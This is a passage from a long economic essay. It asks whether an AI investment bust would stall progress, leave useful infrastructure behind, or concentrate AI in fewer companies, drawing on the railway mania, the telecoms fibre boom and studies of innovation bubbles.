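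A shortage of money is also a different problem from a method that has stopped yielding gains. Pre-training, reinforcement learning and teams of agents all turn more compute into better results, and Alexander himself says new paradigms allow scaling to continue once an old one stops using scale efficiently. A new method could therefore rescue labs that had plenty of compute and no good use for it, but labs that couldn't pay for more compute would need a method that required much less of it.

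Business schools teach an S-curve that relates a technology's performance to the research effort that goes into it, rather than to time. SKMurphy's *Chalk Talk* (2022) credits the consultant Richard Foster with popularising it in *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage*. If effort doubles every year, progress can look rapid from year to year even as each unit of effort achieves less. Yearly progress slows if effort collapses, even at the steepest part of the curve.

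### Do incumbents really adopt the next method?

Foster's book is mostly about companies that fail to move to a new technology. A company that leads in one technology knows how to improve it and can usually see the next improvement coming, so it keeps investing there after the returns have begun to shrink. Meanwhile, a competitor starts on a new curve. Potter's book explains why the leader finds this easy to ignore. Early on, a new technology "often performs significantly worse than an established technology" (quoted by Econlib), even if its ceiling is much higher.

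Clayton Christensen's *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) adds that leading companies can fail by listening to their customers. Among the computer disk drive makers he studied, the established companies were good at developing difficult new components that gave their best customers more of what they already wanted. But they repeatedly lost out to newcomers with smaller drives, which at first held less data and appealed only to buyers in new markets. The smaller drives improved until they were good enough for the established companies' customers too.

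The frontier labs adopted reasoning models quickly. OpenAI released its first, o1, in September 2024, and by the end of February 2025 Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released their own. This is good evidence that a lab can copy a rival's new method within months.

But reasoning models were an easy case on Christensen's account. They ran on the same kind of chips, used the same pre-trained models, and gave existing customers better answers to questions they were already asking. The disk drive companies handled improvements like that well. A harder test would be a method that started out worse than language models at nearly everything customers pay for, or one that didn't fit the way the labs do business.

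Continual learning might be such a method. A system capable of it would keep learning from its work after release, whereas labs today normally freeze a model's parameters before selling access to it. Commenters on the second essay on Astral Codex Ten discussed the researcher Steven Byrnes's argument that developers can't add real continual learning to a model that learned by imitating text, and would need a suitable design from the start. One commenter was less sure of this, but also saw a commercial obstacle, because labs release new models every few months and each customer's copy would have to start learning again after every upgrade. The same commenter thought labs would find continual learning much more attractive if the gains from scaling began to dwindle.

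Alexander could reply that the labs don't have to be first. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, but OpenAI turned the design into a hugely popular chatbot five years later. Google then caught up and runs one of the leading labs today. A newcomer that found the next method might get a year or two ahead, which is less than people who hope for deconcentration would like.

The time it takes to catch up depends on how developed the new method is. Potter, quoted by Econlib, warns that fixing one problem with a young technology "tends to simply reveal more problems". Money helps solve these problems, but not always quickly. If the next method also needed different chips, the labs' existing compute would be worth less to them than Alexander assumes.

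### Two stacks that ended

American Affairs' *The Long March of Process*, another review of Potter's book, describes S-curves stacking on top of one another through industrial history, but also notes Potter's reminder that a new curve isn't always ready to replace an old one.

For more than a century, new ways of making nails replaced old ones. Sichel describes how blacksmiths hammered them out one at a time, at about a minute each, until machines began cutting them from strips of iron. In the late 19th century manufacturers switched to steel wire. The real price of a nail fell about tenfold between the late 1700s and the middle of the 20th century. Most of the fall came in two periods, from the 1820s to 1860 and from the early 1880s to 1930, with two decades of roughly flat prices in between. A prediction in 1880 that nails would get no cheaper would soon have proved wrong, though the same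 prediction in 1930 would have been right, at least for American nails, whose real price has risen since.

Part of the reason is that better manufacturing could reduce less and less of a nail's cost. By the late 1940s materials made up about 40% of the cost, so even if labour and machines had been free, the price could have fallen only about another 60%. The reward for improving nail-making also shrank, as nails fell from 0.4% of American GDP in 1810 to less than 0.01% by 2017.

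The figures showing the later price rise probably don't track the same product throughout, because cheap imports took over much of the market for basic nails and Sichel thinks American manufacturers moved to specialised ones. Nail guns, which became widely available in the 1980s, offset part of the rise by making nails cheaper to drive. In Sichel's example, buying a nail and driving it in costs 7.7 cents with a hammer and 3.6 cents with a nail gun. If language models stopped improving, better software around them could likewise lower the cost of finished work.

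The airspeed record stopped rising for different reasons. The SR-71 Blackbird, an American spy plane, set the current record of 3,530 km/h in 1976, only 6% above the 1965 record. Its engines worked partly as ramjets, which use a plane's own speed to compress incoming air. Alexander suggests that ramjets had reached their limit and that nobody had enough reason to pay for something better.

The lack of a buyer seems to have mattered more. A crewed rocket plane had already flown at twice the SR-71's speed in 1967, and an uncrewed craft with a more advanced air-breathing engine reached three times the SR-71's speed in 2004. Altman, Newdick and Rogoway (2026) report in *Could NASA's SR-71 Blackbird Be Modified To Reach Mach 4?* that even the SR-71's airframe could go faster with new engines.

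Work on very fast aircraft has since picked up. The start-up Hermeus wants to build drones that fly at more than five times the speed of sound, and in November 2026 it announced a partnership with the arms company Northrop Grumman. Trevithick (2026) reports in *High-Speed Aircraft Startup Hermeus Joins Forces With Northrop Grumman* that one of Hermeus's drones broke the sound barrier in May, and that the company hopes the next will pass Mach 2, twice the speed of sound. That target is still below the SR-71's speed of more than Mach 3.

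The record suggests that AI labs could have a promising successor to language models and still stall if a bust left nobody willing to fund its early, unimpressive years. The few months of confusion Alexander describes would have to be short enough that investors kept investing. They did so through the scare of late 2024, but reasoning models were already on sale by then.

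## The case that investors lose and the technology spreads anyway

Stacked S-curves require continued investment, but the third camp's case does not, because a railway or data centre still exists after the people who paid for it have lost their money.

Suppose a company spends 100 on a data centre that has sales of 25 a year for five years and costs 10 a year to run. The site brings in 75 after running costs, so the company loses a quarter of what it spent. But the site is still worth running, because its sales exceed its running costs. If the company fails at once and a buyer pays 40 for the site, the buyer can break even on sales of 18 a year, whereas the first owner needed 30. The overbuilding that ruins the investors therefore also makes the service cheap. DeLong, in *Bubbles productive and unproductive*, quotes the economist William Janeway, who calls such episodes "productive bubbles"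 and points out that the companies that built the infrastructure went bust.

### Perez's two periods

Carlota Perez made the best-known version of this argument in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*, published in 2002, after the dot-com crash. Perez thinks a technological revolution lasts 50 to 60 years, with an installation period, then a deployment period, and usually a crash between them.

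Installation begins with a breakthrough that makes something widely useful much cheaper. By then, profits in older industries have fallen, so investors looking for better returns move their money to the new one. The first investors do well and others follow them. In the second half of installation, which Perez calls the frenzy, share prices stop tracking dividends and investors pay for far more capacity than customers can yet use. Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles* draws the usual conclusion that these investments are necessary even when they are not financially wise, because the deployment period builds on them.

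In Perez's account, the crash that follows matters because it changes who decides what gets built. During installation, financiers decide. They can move their money quickly and want share prices to rise, so they back wild experiments and build well ahead of demand. The crash discredits them, and the assets pass at low prices to what Perez calls production capital, the managers and engineers who run businesses. These people know one industry, can't easily leave it, and make money by selling more of what it produces, so they put their profits into finding new uses and customers. Angry savers also push governments to write new rules for finance. The historian Margaret O'Mara makes a similar point in Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*, citing the regulation that followed the Great Depression and the long American growth that many people credit to it.

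The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025) is one of many articles that apply Perez's five revolutions to AI. In outline they are:

| Revolution | Starting event | Crash | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution | 1771, Arkwright's cotton mill at Cromford | 1793, after a canal boom | Britain's first great industrial expansion |
| Steam and railways | 1829, trials of the *Rocket* locomotive | 1847, after the railway mania | The Victorian boom |
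| Steel, electricity and heavy engineering | 1875, Carnegie's steelworks near Pittsburgh | 1893 | The Belle Époque |
| Oil, cars and mass production | 1908, Ford's Model T | 1929 | The boom after the Second World War |
| Information and telecommunications | 1971, Intel's microprocessor | 2000 | In dispute |

Perez's theory rests on only five cases, and the last hasn't finished. She treats the crashes of 2000 and 2008 as two parts of one turning point, after which a golden age may still arrive. But by her dating, the turning point lasted two years in the 1840s and fourteen years in the United States after 1929. If it can last more than 25 years, it is hard to say what would count against the theory.

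The same complaint applies to the dates. America's railway boom of the 1860s and early 1870s ended in the panic of 1873 and a worldwide depression, but Perez has no turning point near 1873. She doesn't have one for the electronics boom of the 1960s either. The trouble is that, with enough ingenuity, one could probably fit both booms into her scheme.

Some crashes also set a technology back in one place while it spreads elsewhere. Goldfarb and Kirsch, in *Bubbles and Crashes*, give the example of electric arc lighting in London. In the first five months of 1882, British electrical companies registered with £9 million of authorised capital. In mid-May the leading one lost £600,000 in market value in three trading days. Parliament, encouraged by the gas companies, then passed a law that slowed the spread of electric light, and London stayed dark well into the 1890s while Paris and New York were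 lit.

Perez's scheme doesn't help much with timing either. In her five cases, the crash came between 18 and 29 years after the starting event, or about 22 years on average. Creative Strategies' *The AI Bubble Question* includes a scenario in which AI is the start of a sixth revolution. In that scenario, the average would put the crash around 2034 if the starting event was the deep learning breakthrough of 2012, or around 2044 if it was the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

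### The railway mania

The details of particular busts are better evidence than the scheme. People most often mention the British railway mania of the 1840s. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko reconstructed it from company records, newspapers and later economic statistics in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010).

Railway promoters needed permission from Parliament, because only Parliament could force landowners to sell. It authorised 91 miles of line in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. By 1850 the figure was down to 8. Companies never built some of these lines, and the rest took years, so the spending peaked well after the excitement did:

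| | 1845 | 1847 | 1850 | 1852 | 1860 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway investment (£ million) | 13.1 | 43.9 | 13.1 | 9.7 | 10.9 |
| Investment as a share of GDP | 2.4% | 7.3% | 2.5% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Miles in service | 2,441 | 3,945 | 6,621 | 7,336 | 10,433 |
| Revenue (£ million) | 6.1 | 8.4 | 12.7 | 15.0 | 26.4 |
| Revenue per mile (£) | 2,499 | 2,129 | 1,918 | 2,045 | 2,530 |

From 1845 to 1850 investors put £158 million into British railways, more than a quarter of a year's national income. The $720–740 billion that the four big American spenders forecast for 2026 is a little over 2% of American GDP. Railway investment in the peak year of the mania was roughly three times as large a share of the economy.

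Odlyzko calculates that investors were in effect counting on revenue of about £60 million a year by 1850 or 1852, but they got £15 million. They had hoped for profits of 10%, but revenue in 1852 was only 5.6% of all the capital invested in the railways, before the companies paid for coal and staff. Charlotte Brontë wrote at the end of 1849 that her shares in the York and North Midland Railway, first sold at £50, had once reached £120 but were down to £20. Charles Darwin's shares, in a stronger company, were down only about 55% from the peak. Railway shares as a whole never fell so low again in the 19th century.

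Odlyzko told Transformer that hardly any of the new railway lines went unused, because they earned enough to cover their running expenses, as in the data centre example. Total revenue rose every year through the crash. Revenue per mile fell by more than a quarter between 1845 and 1848, because track opened faster than traffic grew, but was back above its 1845 level by 1856. The investors' estimate of how large the network would become was reasonable too. They expected 20,000 to 30,000 miles by about 1851, and Britain reached about 24,000, but not until the early 1920s.

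Investors don't always lose, even in a mania. Britain's railway boom of the 1830s, about half the size of the boom of the 1840s, seemed to have collapsed in 1837, but a few years later the lines built during it were making good money. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, describes it as a wildly speculative episode that rewarded the people who took part. That success did harm later, because investors who remembered that the gloomy predictions of the 1830s had been wrong had a plausible reason to ignore the warnings of the 1840s. Promoters in the 1830s had forecast revenue by counting the existing traffic on roads and canals, and their forecasts were remarkably accurate. Odlyzko thinks that examining this method carefully would have shown that the much larger network of the 1840s couldn't be profitable.

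Britain's gain from the railways is harder to measure than the usual story suggests. The economy grew quickly for about 25 years after 1850, but people have argued since the 1850s about how much of that growth came from railways. The network was also wasteful. Odlyzko (2016), in *The Early British Railway System, the Casson Counterfactual*, discusses Mark Casson's estimate that a better-planned system could have done the same job just before the First World War with 25–35% less track and cost. Odlyzko blames much of the excess on decisions made in the 1830s and 1840s. Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, asked Odlyzko and the financial historians William Quinn and John Turner about the idea that the mania was worth it because Britain got its railways. All three were less enthusiastic about the idea than its usual supporters.

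### The telecoms boom

IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025) compares AI with a more recent boom, the rush to build internet infrastructure between 1998 and 2000. The heavy spending went into long-distance fibre-optic cable rather than the more famous failed shopping websites, which built very little. Odlyzko estimates that American companies spent about $100 billion on the cable.

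They spent it because nearly everyone in the business believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which is more than tenfold a year. Odlyzko pointed out at the time that traffic was only doubling each year. That was still very fast, but the gap between the two rates compounds. Suppose a company laid enough cable for two years of tenfold growth, or 100 times its starting traffic. After two years of doubling, it would be carrying four times its starting traffic and using 4% of the cable. The rest would be dark, meaning unused, and the cable would take 6.6 years to fill. Cable laid for three years of tenfold growth would take ten years to fill.

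Few companies with debts can wait that long. Several of the cable builders went bankrupt, and Transformer reports that the survivors lost 90% or more of their peak value. The wider Nasdaq index, which is full of technology shares, fell nearly 77% between March 2000 and September 2002, a loss of $4.4 trillion. According to Goldfarb and Kirsch, it did not recover its value, adjusted for inflation, until January 2018.

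Unused cable could stay in the ground until demand grew. Most of the cost of a fibre network is in digging trenches and laying ducts, which last for decades, and it is fairly cheap to pull better fibre through them later. Creative Strategies, a consultancy, says the fibre that looked wildly excessive in 2001 was in full use by 2010.

Some of the money built no infrastructure. European phone companies spent about as much again, some €100 billion, on radio spectrum licences for third-generation mobile networks, which governments sold at auction. Odlyzko counts this as the other great investment disaster of the period. The money went to the governments, and the companies still had to find more before they could build anything.

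Being right about the technology didn't protect investors either. Someone who foresaw in 2000 that people would buy toys on the internet could have lost everything on the online toy shop eToys. Early that year eToys had a market value of $7.7 billion, 35% more than the chain Toys "R" Us, which took in as much money in one day as eToys had in all of 1999. The eToys website shut in March 2001. Investors in Toys "R" Us weren't safe in the long run, because it went bankrupt in 2018, beaten by general retailers such as Walmart and Amazon.

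### How often new technologies bring bubbles

Railways and fibre are the examples people remember, so we can't infer from them what usually happens. Two groups of researchers have tried to find out using larger samples.

*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (2018), by Alina and Sorin Sorescu and two colleagues, examined 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000. It used statistical tests to look for a rapid rise and then a fall in the share prices of the companies behind each innovation after it went on sale, and found such a bubble in 73% of cases. Articles about AI now cite this result. *The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust*, for instance, reports that 37 of 51 technological innovations led to bubbles. An earlier version of the paper, *Two Centuries of Epochal Innovation and Stock Market Bubbles* (2014), used only 16 innovations.

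The base rate is nearly three in four, though with 51 cases sampling error alone would allow a range of about 59% to 83%. It applies to important innovations that came from companies with traded shares, a group that certainly includes AI. The study also links larger bubbles to innovations that are more radical, more visible to the public, and more useful to other industries as they spread (the way smartphones created a market for apps). AI would rate highly on all three.

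However, the 73% figure is not evidence that technologies survive their bubbles, or that AI would, because the sample consists of innovations that people now regard as major. An invention that attracted a frenzy and then vanished had little chance of being included.

The same study found that shares in the innovating companies beat the market over the whole bubble, including the fall. People who bought at the start generally did well, and the losses fell on those who bought late. The Sorescus define a bubble only as a fast rise in prices followed by a fall, so investors may not have overpaid in all 37 cases. The companies also used the high prices to raise new capital. INFORMS's *A study of 175 years of stock market activity* (2018) reports that this capital was associated with faster growth in public awareness of the innovation, even after the bubble burst.

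Goldfarb and Kirsch wanted to know why some technologies attract bubbles and others don't, so they needed examples of both. They compare the usual approach of studying only bubbles to finding that Triple Crown winners ate a lot of oats, when the horses that finished last may have eaten just as many. They took 58 innovations from a list economists had compiled to study long waves in the economy. Smith Brain Trust's *Stop Investing in What You Know* (2019) gives the range as vulcanised rubber to the hovercraft. Some of these technologies had no listed company whose fortunes depended on them, so there were no shares in which a bubble could form. Bubbles should therefore be rarer in this sample than in the Sorescus', and neither rate is wrong, because they measure different things.

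Goldfarb and Kirsch identify four conditions that make a bubble more likely:

- It is uncertain who will make money from the technology, and how.
- Investors can buy shares in "pure plays", companies that depend almost entirely on it.
- There is a good story about its future, often one of inevitability.
- Many inexperienced people are investing.

Radio had all of these in the 1920s. A share in the Radio Corporation of America cost $43 in January 1926, $568 in September 1929 and $15 in 1932. By the time the price recovered, in the 1960s, the company made most of its money from television. Insulin transformed the lives of children with diabetes but brought no speculation, and neither did polyester or the laser.

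Charles Brush, an American, invented the arc lamps that did so badly in London, but they caused no bubble in his home city of Cleveland. Although crowds there were just as impressed, shares in the city's electrical companies hardly traded, because a small circle of local businessmen owned them and mostly meant to keep them. In London, investors could buy shares and wait up to two weeks to pay, which made it easy to gamble with money they didn't have.

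Access may also explain why the AI boom is becoming more like a classic bubble. For years the public couldn't buy shares in the frontier labs, only in chip makers and in hyperscalers with large other businesses. Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 gave ordinary investors a pure-play AI stock. Goldfarb and Kirsch don't consider their conditions necessary or sufficient for a bubble, though, and some technologies met them without one. The framework is also no guide to timing. When the book came out in 2019, Goldfarb was asked in Maryland Today's *Exploring Bubble Trouble* whether any other bubbles were forming. He answered, "Certainly in machine learning," and gave self-driving cars as his example. He may yet be right about machine learning in general, but anyone who sold everything then would have missed the whole of the present boom.

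### What AI data centres would leave behind

Railways and fibre lasted long enough for demand to catch up with them, but Perez herself doubts that AI data centres belong in the same category. She told Transformer that infrastructure matters in her theory because it opens markets that producers couldn't reach before. Canals, railways, the telegraph and electricity all did that, and a bubble helps because a network is of little use until it is complete. AI data centres make a product that is sold over the internet, which already reaches the world's markets. Perez therefore classes them as production capacity, like "very expensive steel plants or hydroelectric plants".

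This weakens the third camp's case less than it might seem, because an earlier bubble already built the network AI needs. A farmer in 1845 couldn't use a railway until somebody laid track to the district, but anyone with a phone can use a language model now. Perez does, however, remove the consolation that the money will turn out to have been well spent. She also makes it harder to treat AI as the start of a sixth revolution. If AI is a late product of the information revolution, her scheme gives no particular reason to expect a golden age after its crash.

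Shane Greenstein, an economist at Harvard Business School, worries that AI data centres will be hard to reuse. He told Transformer that companies expect some of them to last perhaps only three to five years. They rely on graphics processors, which are excellent at the arithmetic AI needs but inefficient at most other work, including storage and backup. Many also stand where land and power are cheap, far from the people who might use them. A Chicago plant that used to print telephone directories is now a data centre, but Greenstein finds it much harder to think of another use for an AI data centre in the middle of Louisiana.

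Distance is probably the weaker of his objections. A reader of the article replied that a signal takes about 51 milliseconds to travel from San Francisco to New Orleans and back, and less than 100 to reach the East Coast and return. ChatGPT took about 530 milliseconds to produce the first piece of an answer, so the trip to New Orleans would add about a tenth to a wait that few users notice, except in live translation and voice calls. These measurements suggest that a remote site built to train models could answer questions for users across the country. But Greenstein's point about the chips still holds for an owner who wants to use the site for something other than AI.

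Nesta's *What is left if the AI bubble bursts?* puts chips at 60% of the cost. If they last four years and everything else lasts twenty, then of every $100 spent, about $32 worth would still be useful after four years, out of the $40 that went on buildings, cooling and power connections. That is a significant amount, but a railway still had nearly all of its useful life left at the same age.

The short life of chips also limits how far AI could repeat the telecoms experience. A cable could sit unused for 6.6 years until the traffic arrived. If AI companies overestimated demand as badly as the cable companies did, most of their chips would be obsolete before the customers arrived, and anyone who bought them for a few cents on the dollar would have to find a use for them immediately. Nesta suggests weather forecasting and scientific research, and thinks governments should plan now to buy surplus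 clusters cheaply. Transformer mentions cryptocurrency mining.

Nesta argues that the boom's legacy would lie in its power stations, its data and what its engineers had learned, which is not where people tend to look. Data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and Nesta expects that share to more than double by 2030. Some technology companies are building their own power stations. These power stations could be useful for decades if they run on renewable energy and connect to the rest of the grid. The data that companies have collected might also be valuable to others, much as the landing slots of Monarch, a failed airline, were worth more than its planes, though the companies didn't always have permission to use the data.

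Trained models should last especially well because a model is a file, which doesn't wear out and costs almost nothing to copy. If the developer released it openly, anyone can keep using it after the developer fails, on whatever chips they can find. The model would slowly go out of date because its training data wouldn't cover later events, and a closed model might end up with a creditor who didn't know how to use it. But nobody would have to pay for the training run again, whereas Britain's railway companies had to keep paying to maintain thousands of miles of track.

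Most of this matters only if AI's own customers disappear. If they stay, data centres can keep doing what their owners built them for, and Greenstein's question about other uses hardly comes up. Customers did stay in the railway and telecoms busts. Railway revenue more than doubled between 1845 and 1852, while shareholders were losing their savings, and internet traffic grew until it filled the cable. Investors in both cases were right that demand would grow but misjudged how fast. AI would be different if users would pay only prices that didn't cover its running costs, because then even a buyer who got a data centre for free would switch it off.

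A bust might also stop construction sooner than it did in the 1840s. Railway investment in 1850, when shareholders were in despair, was still higher than in any year before the mania, because so much had already been spent on unfinished lines that completing them for a small return seemed better than abandoning them. A data centre is easier to leave half done. TechCentral.ie's *The AI boom's infrastructure problem* quotes the Uptime Institute, which advises data centre operators, as expecting that many of the announced sites "will never be built, or will be built and populated only partially". Sites that were never built would leave nothing behind, but a powered building with few chips in it would still be useful to a later owner, because the building and the power connection last longer than the chips.

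## The case that a bust would leave AI in fewer hands

Cheap data centres help newcomers only if newcomers can afford them, and in a bust the companies with money tend to be those that were already large. Wheeler (2026), a former chair of America's telecoms regulator, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a railway-style bust could let dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

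### What Google could afford

In a reply to Armstrong's essay *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, one writer supposes that the bubble bursts before 2031 and that a company such as Google survives in reasonable shape. To keep scaling, Google would need 2–4 gigawatts of capacity for training by 2030, and as much again for running its models. (A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.) The writer thinks annual revenue of about $10 billion per gigawatt, or $40–80 billion in total, would cover that, and notes that Google had spent this kind of money on data centres for years. Google could also take on the failed companies' researchers and their almost finished sites.

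Google's parent company, Alphabet, has much less cash to spare now than when the reply appeared. In the third quarter of 2026, its businesses brought in $42.3 billion in cash and its capital expenditure was $51.4 billion, leaving free cash flow of −$9.1 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Free cash flow was also negative in the previous quarter, and Alphabet announced in June that it had raised $84.8 billion by selling shares (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*).

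But free cash flow is negative because Alphabet chooses to build so much. Its businesses generated $127 billion in cash in the first nine months of the year, or about $170 billion a year, and the reply's $40–80 billion would take between a quarter and a half of that. If Alphabet cut its own building back to that $40–80 billion, it would have plenty left to buy what other companies had built.

Google may not be able to cut its spending quickly, though. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reports that Alphabet has commitments of $1.08 trillion stretching past 2031, which is more than six years of cash at the current rate. Some of its income also depends on the boom, since Google Cloud earned $30.7 billion of the quarter's $127.6 billion in revenue and its customers include AI companies that a bust would hurt. The reply is probably right that Google could keep a frontier lab going,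 but it is less certain that Google could also make acquisitions.

### What would be for sale

Neoclouds are the most likely sellers. In *What happens if your neocloud fails?*, one expert told Kulp (2026) that a failed neocloud's assets would still exist and would probably be sold at a new price.

The commentator Patrick Feeley explains in *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (2026) how a neocloud could fail while its customers were still paying. Suppose it borrows $700 million to buy a $1 billion cluster of chips. Rents for the H100, an Nvidia chip, fell about 57% between the second half of 2023 and October 2025. If resale prices fell as fast, the chips would be worth $430 million after two years, much less than the original loan. The company can carry on as long as lenders renew the loan. If they refuse, it has to repay them from shrinking income within a few years.

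Feeley thinks lenders now want borrowers to have income that doesn't depend on the price of compute. SpaceX, which sells rocket launches and satellite internet, has just borrowed $40 billion for AI chips. CoreWeave paid 2.25 percentage points over the benchmark rate on a loan in March and 5.5 points over it in August, although riskier customers backed the second loan. In a bust, lenders' preference for outside income would push companies without it into selling and let companies with it borrow to buy.

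Feeley expects buyers to care more about power than about chips. Nvidia can always make more chips, but the typical American power project completed in 2025 took 61 months to go from requesting a grid connection to operating. That figure describes power plants, so it is only a rough guide to the wait for a data centre. Local opposition to new data centres makes existing sites scarcer still. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballots in November, according to MacCarthy and Klaus's *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (2026). But Congress has since passed a bill to speed up permits, which should make existing sites less valuable.

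But the giants might not want the sites. In October Microsoft cancelled a British data centre project with the neocloud Nscale, as Wheatley (2026) reports in *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk*. A company that thinks it has too many data centres may let a competitor's stand empty rather than buy them.

Researchers are harder to acquire than buildings because they can leave. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, report that Jeff Dean, for many years one of Google's most senior AI researchers, has raised $1.2 billion for a new lab without saying what it will build. The news came after two months of falling chip shares. Only the most famous researchers could raise that much, and a real bust would make it harder even for them.

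### Who ended up with the telecoms networks

After the telecoms bust, a network could sell for far less than it had cost to build. Feeley notes that Global Crossing said it had spent more than $15 billion on its fibre network. Its bankruptcy reduced about $11 billion of debt and preferred stock to $200 million, and in December 2003 Singapore Technologies Telemedia bought 61.5% of the company for $250 million. That price valued all the shares at about $407 million and, with the remaining debt, the whole business at roughly $600 million, or 4% of what the network had cost.

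After WorldCom collapsed, its business sold at a smaller discount and to a more powerful owner. During the boom, WorldCom offered $37 billion for MCI, another long-distance company. The Economic Policy Institute warned that together they would have a quarter of the American long-distance market and at least half of the internet backbone, its main high-capacity links. WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002 after an accounting scandal and emerged in 2004 as MCI. In 2005 it accepted an $8.4 billion offer from Verizon, a large local phone company. That was 23% of what WorldCom had offered for MCI alone, though the $37 billion was a boom-time price, not a construction cost.

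Haley (2005), in *MCI Returns to Verizon*, reports that MCI turned down a higher offer than Verizon's, $9.7 billion from the smaller company Qwest, partly because MCI thought it needed scale and a strong mobile business. A buyer's size can therefore matter more to a seller than an extra $1.3 billion. Another local phone company, SBC, bought the long-distance company AT&T at about the same time. An analyst quoted in Internet News' *And Then There Were Two in Telecom?* expected the two merged companies to dominate the American market.

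About ten years after the crash, the fibre networks were also in fewer hands:

| Network | Soon after the crash | Later buyer |
|---|---|---|
| WorldCom/MCI | Independent again in 2004 | Verizon, 2006 |
| Global Crossing | Singapore Technologies Telemedia, 2003 | Level 3, 2011 |
| 360networks | Independent | Zayo, 2011 |
| Metromedia Fiber (later AboveNet) | Independent again in 2003 | Zayo, 2012, for $2.2 billion |

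Another phone company, CenturyLink, bought Level 3 itself in 2017. But the middle column doesn't fit the case for concentration well, because the first bargains didn't all go to American giants. Global Crossing went to a Singaporean company, an Indian company bought a transatlantic cable from Tyco for $130 million in 2005, and Zayo didn't exist during the boom. Most of the consolidation came later, through ordinary mergers. Some of it might have happened without a bust, because mobile phones and internet calls were already taking business from the long-distance companies.

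The biggest gains from cheap network capacity went to companies that owned no cables. Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* gives online shops, streaming and cloud computing as examples. Start-ups paid the same rates for bandwidth as established businesses, and network owners couldn't easily see which new services were succeeding or build rivals to them. Users of American railways also gained. By the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the track, but farmers kept much of the benefit of reaching larger markets.

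Kshirsagar doubts that AI would work out this way. A company that rents a model shows the model's owner how it uses the model, and the owner may already sell competing software. The company also rents the part of its product that does the reasoning, whereas Netflix rented only Amazon's servers and wrote its own programs. Yet model owners mostly charge every customer the same price for each word or so of text. They could capture most of the gains only if customers had no alternative.

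### Governments as the steady customer

AI companies might also survive a bust by finding customers who would stay through it. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) predicts that companies short of money would cut staff, raise prices and pursue defence and national security contracts. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon gave such contracts to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI.

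These military contracts were worth up to $200 million each. Together they equal about 0.1% of what the four biggest spenders plan to invest in 2026, so military demand would have to grow enormously to replace the customers lost in a bust. It could still determine which smaller companies survived, or who bought them. MCI had large contracts with government agencies, and Internet News' *Verizon Completes MCI Takeover* reports that the local phone companies considered long-term, high-margin contracts like these crucial to their future. In MCI's case, government work made a weakened company more attractive to a giant but didn't keep it independent.

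Governments could also rescue companies directly. Feeley expects that some public body will eventually decide a powered site is too strategic to shut down. Sherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, urges policymakers to prepare now to refuse bailouts. A bailout would keep the giants from taking over the rescued companies, but it would also keep newcomers from getting those companies' data centres.

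### China

Chatham House thinks China could gain most from a Western bust. The state and private investors both fund Chinese AI companies. Universities, smaller companies and hedge funds also do some of the work. If American companies retreated to expensive products and government work, Chinese companies could supply everyone else with cheap models, as they did with solar panels and electric cars. Countries that built those models into their infrastructure would then find it costly to switch.

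Part of this argument rests on a claim that language models had reached a plateau, and that claim has not held up. A shortage of money alone could still make American companies retreat, but the argument depends more on what causes the bust. People discussing Armstrong's essay pointed out that a loss of investor confidence might spare Chinese companies with state support, while a technical obstacle would stop them too once they reached it. One commenter thought Chinese companies catch up within about half a year by distilling leading models, which means training their own models on the outputs of the leading ones. If so, a bust that stopped American labs from making better models would also leave Chinese labs with less to copy.

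China is also short of chips. Rike and Buchanan, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, report that Chinese companies got as much as a quarter of their AI computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, and that new American export controls have now disrupted this supply. A bust could ease the shortage by making chips cheaper, but only if Chinese companies can get them under the controls.

Even if Chatham House is right, AI might not end up in fewer hands worldwide. A country choosing between one American supplier and several Chinese ones has more options than it would if three American companies were the only suppliers, although it may not like those options.

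### Would access spread anyway?

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are the best reason to think narrow ownership might not matter much, but somebody has to pay to train each new one. MacCarthy and Klaus report that companies are already moving to these models to save money. Armstrong argued that they limit what the leading companies can charge, and Kshirsagar regards them as the main counterweight to the largest companies. But Amazon, which has just released an open-weight model, could decide not to release another. After a bust, people might have free models that were slowly going out of date while a few companies sold better ones.

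There is more disagreement about second-hand chips. Kshirsagar calls two-year-old H100s "comparatively worthless" in a bust, because only companies with a steady supply of cash could keep buying the latest chips. The reply to Armstrong predicts that older chips will become useful again for running leading models as the shortage of suitable hardware eases. Feeley's figure supports the reply, at least up to 2025, since customers still find a chip useful when it rents for 43% of its earlier price, even though it is a bad investment for its owner. Companies should also buy fewer new chips in a bust, so the old ones would become outdated more slowly. Old chips would help a newcomer more with running an existing model than with training one to compete with Google's.

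Competition law restrained WorldCom during the boom. From 1998 the US Justice Department challenged its attempts to buy three competing backbone companies, and each time WorldCom either sold part of the business or abandoned the purchase, according to Preston, McFarland and Gurrea (2005), in *An Economic Analysis of the Competitive Effects*. After the bust, regulators allowed the Verizon and SBC deals. American law can allow a company to buy even a close competitor that would otherwise fail, if no better buyer exists, and a bust would produce many such cases. Enforcement already looks weak. MacFarlane (2026), in *Paving the way for job losses*, describes a report in which Senate Democrats accuse the Justice Department of giving mergers only "minimal review". The accusation is partisan, but the report's count of 30 mergers worth over $10 billion in 2025, more than in any of the previous three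 years, is easier to check.

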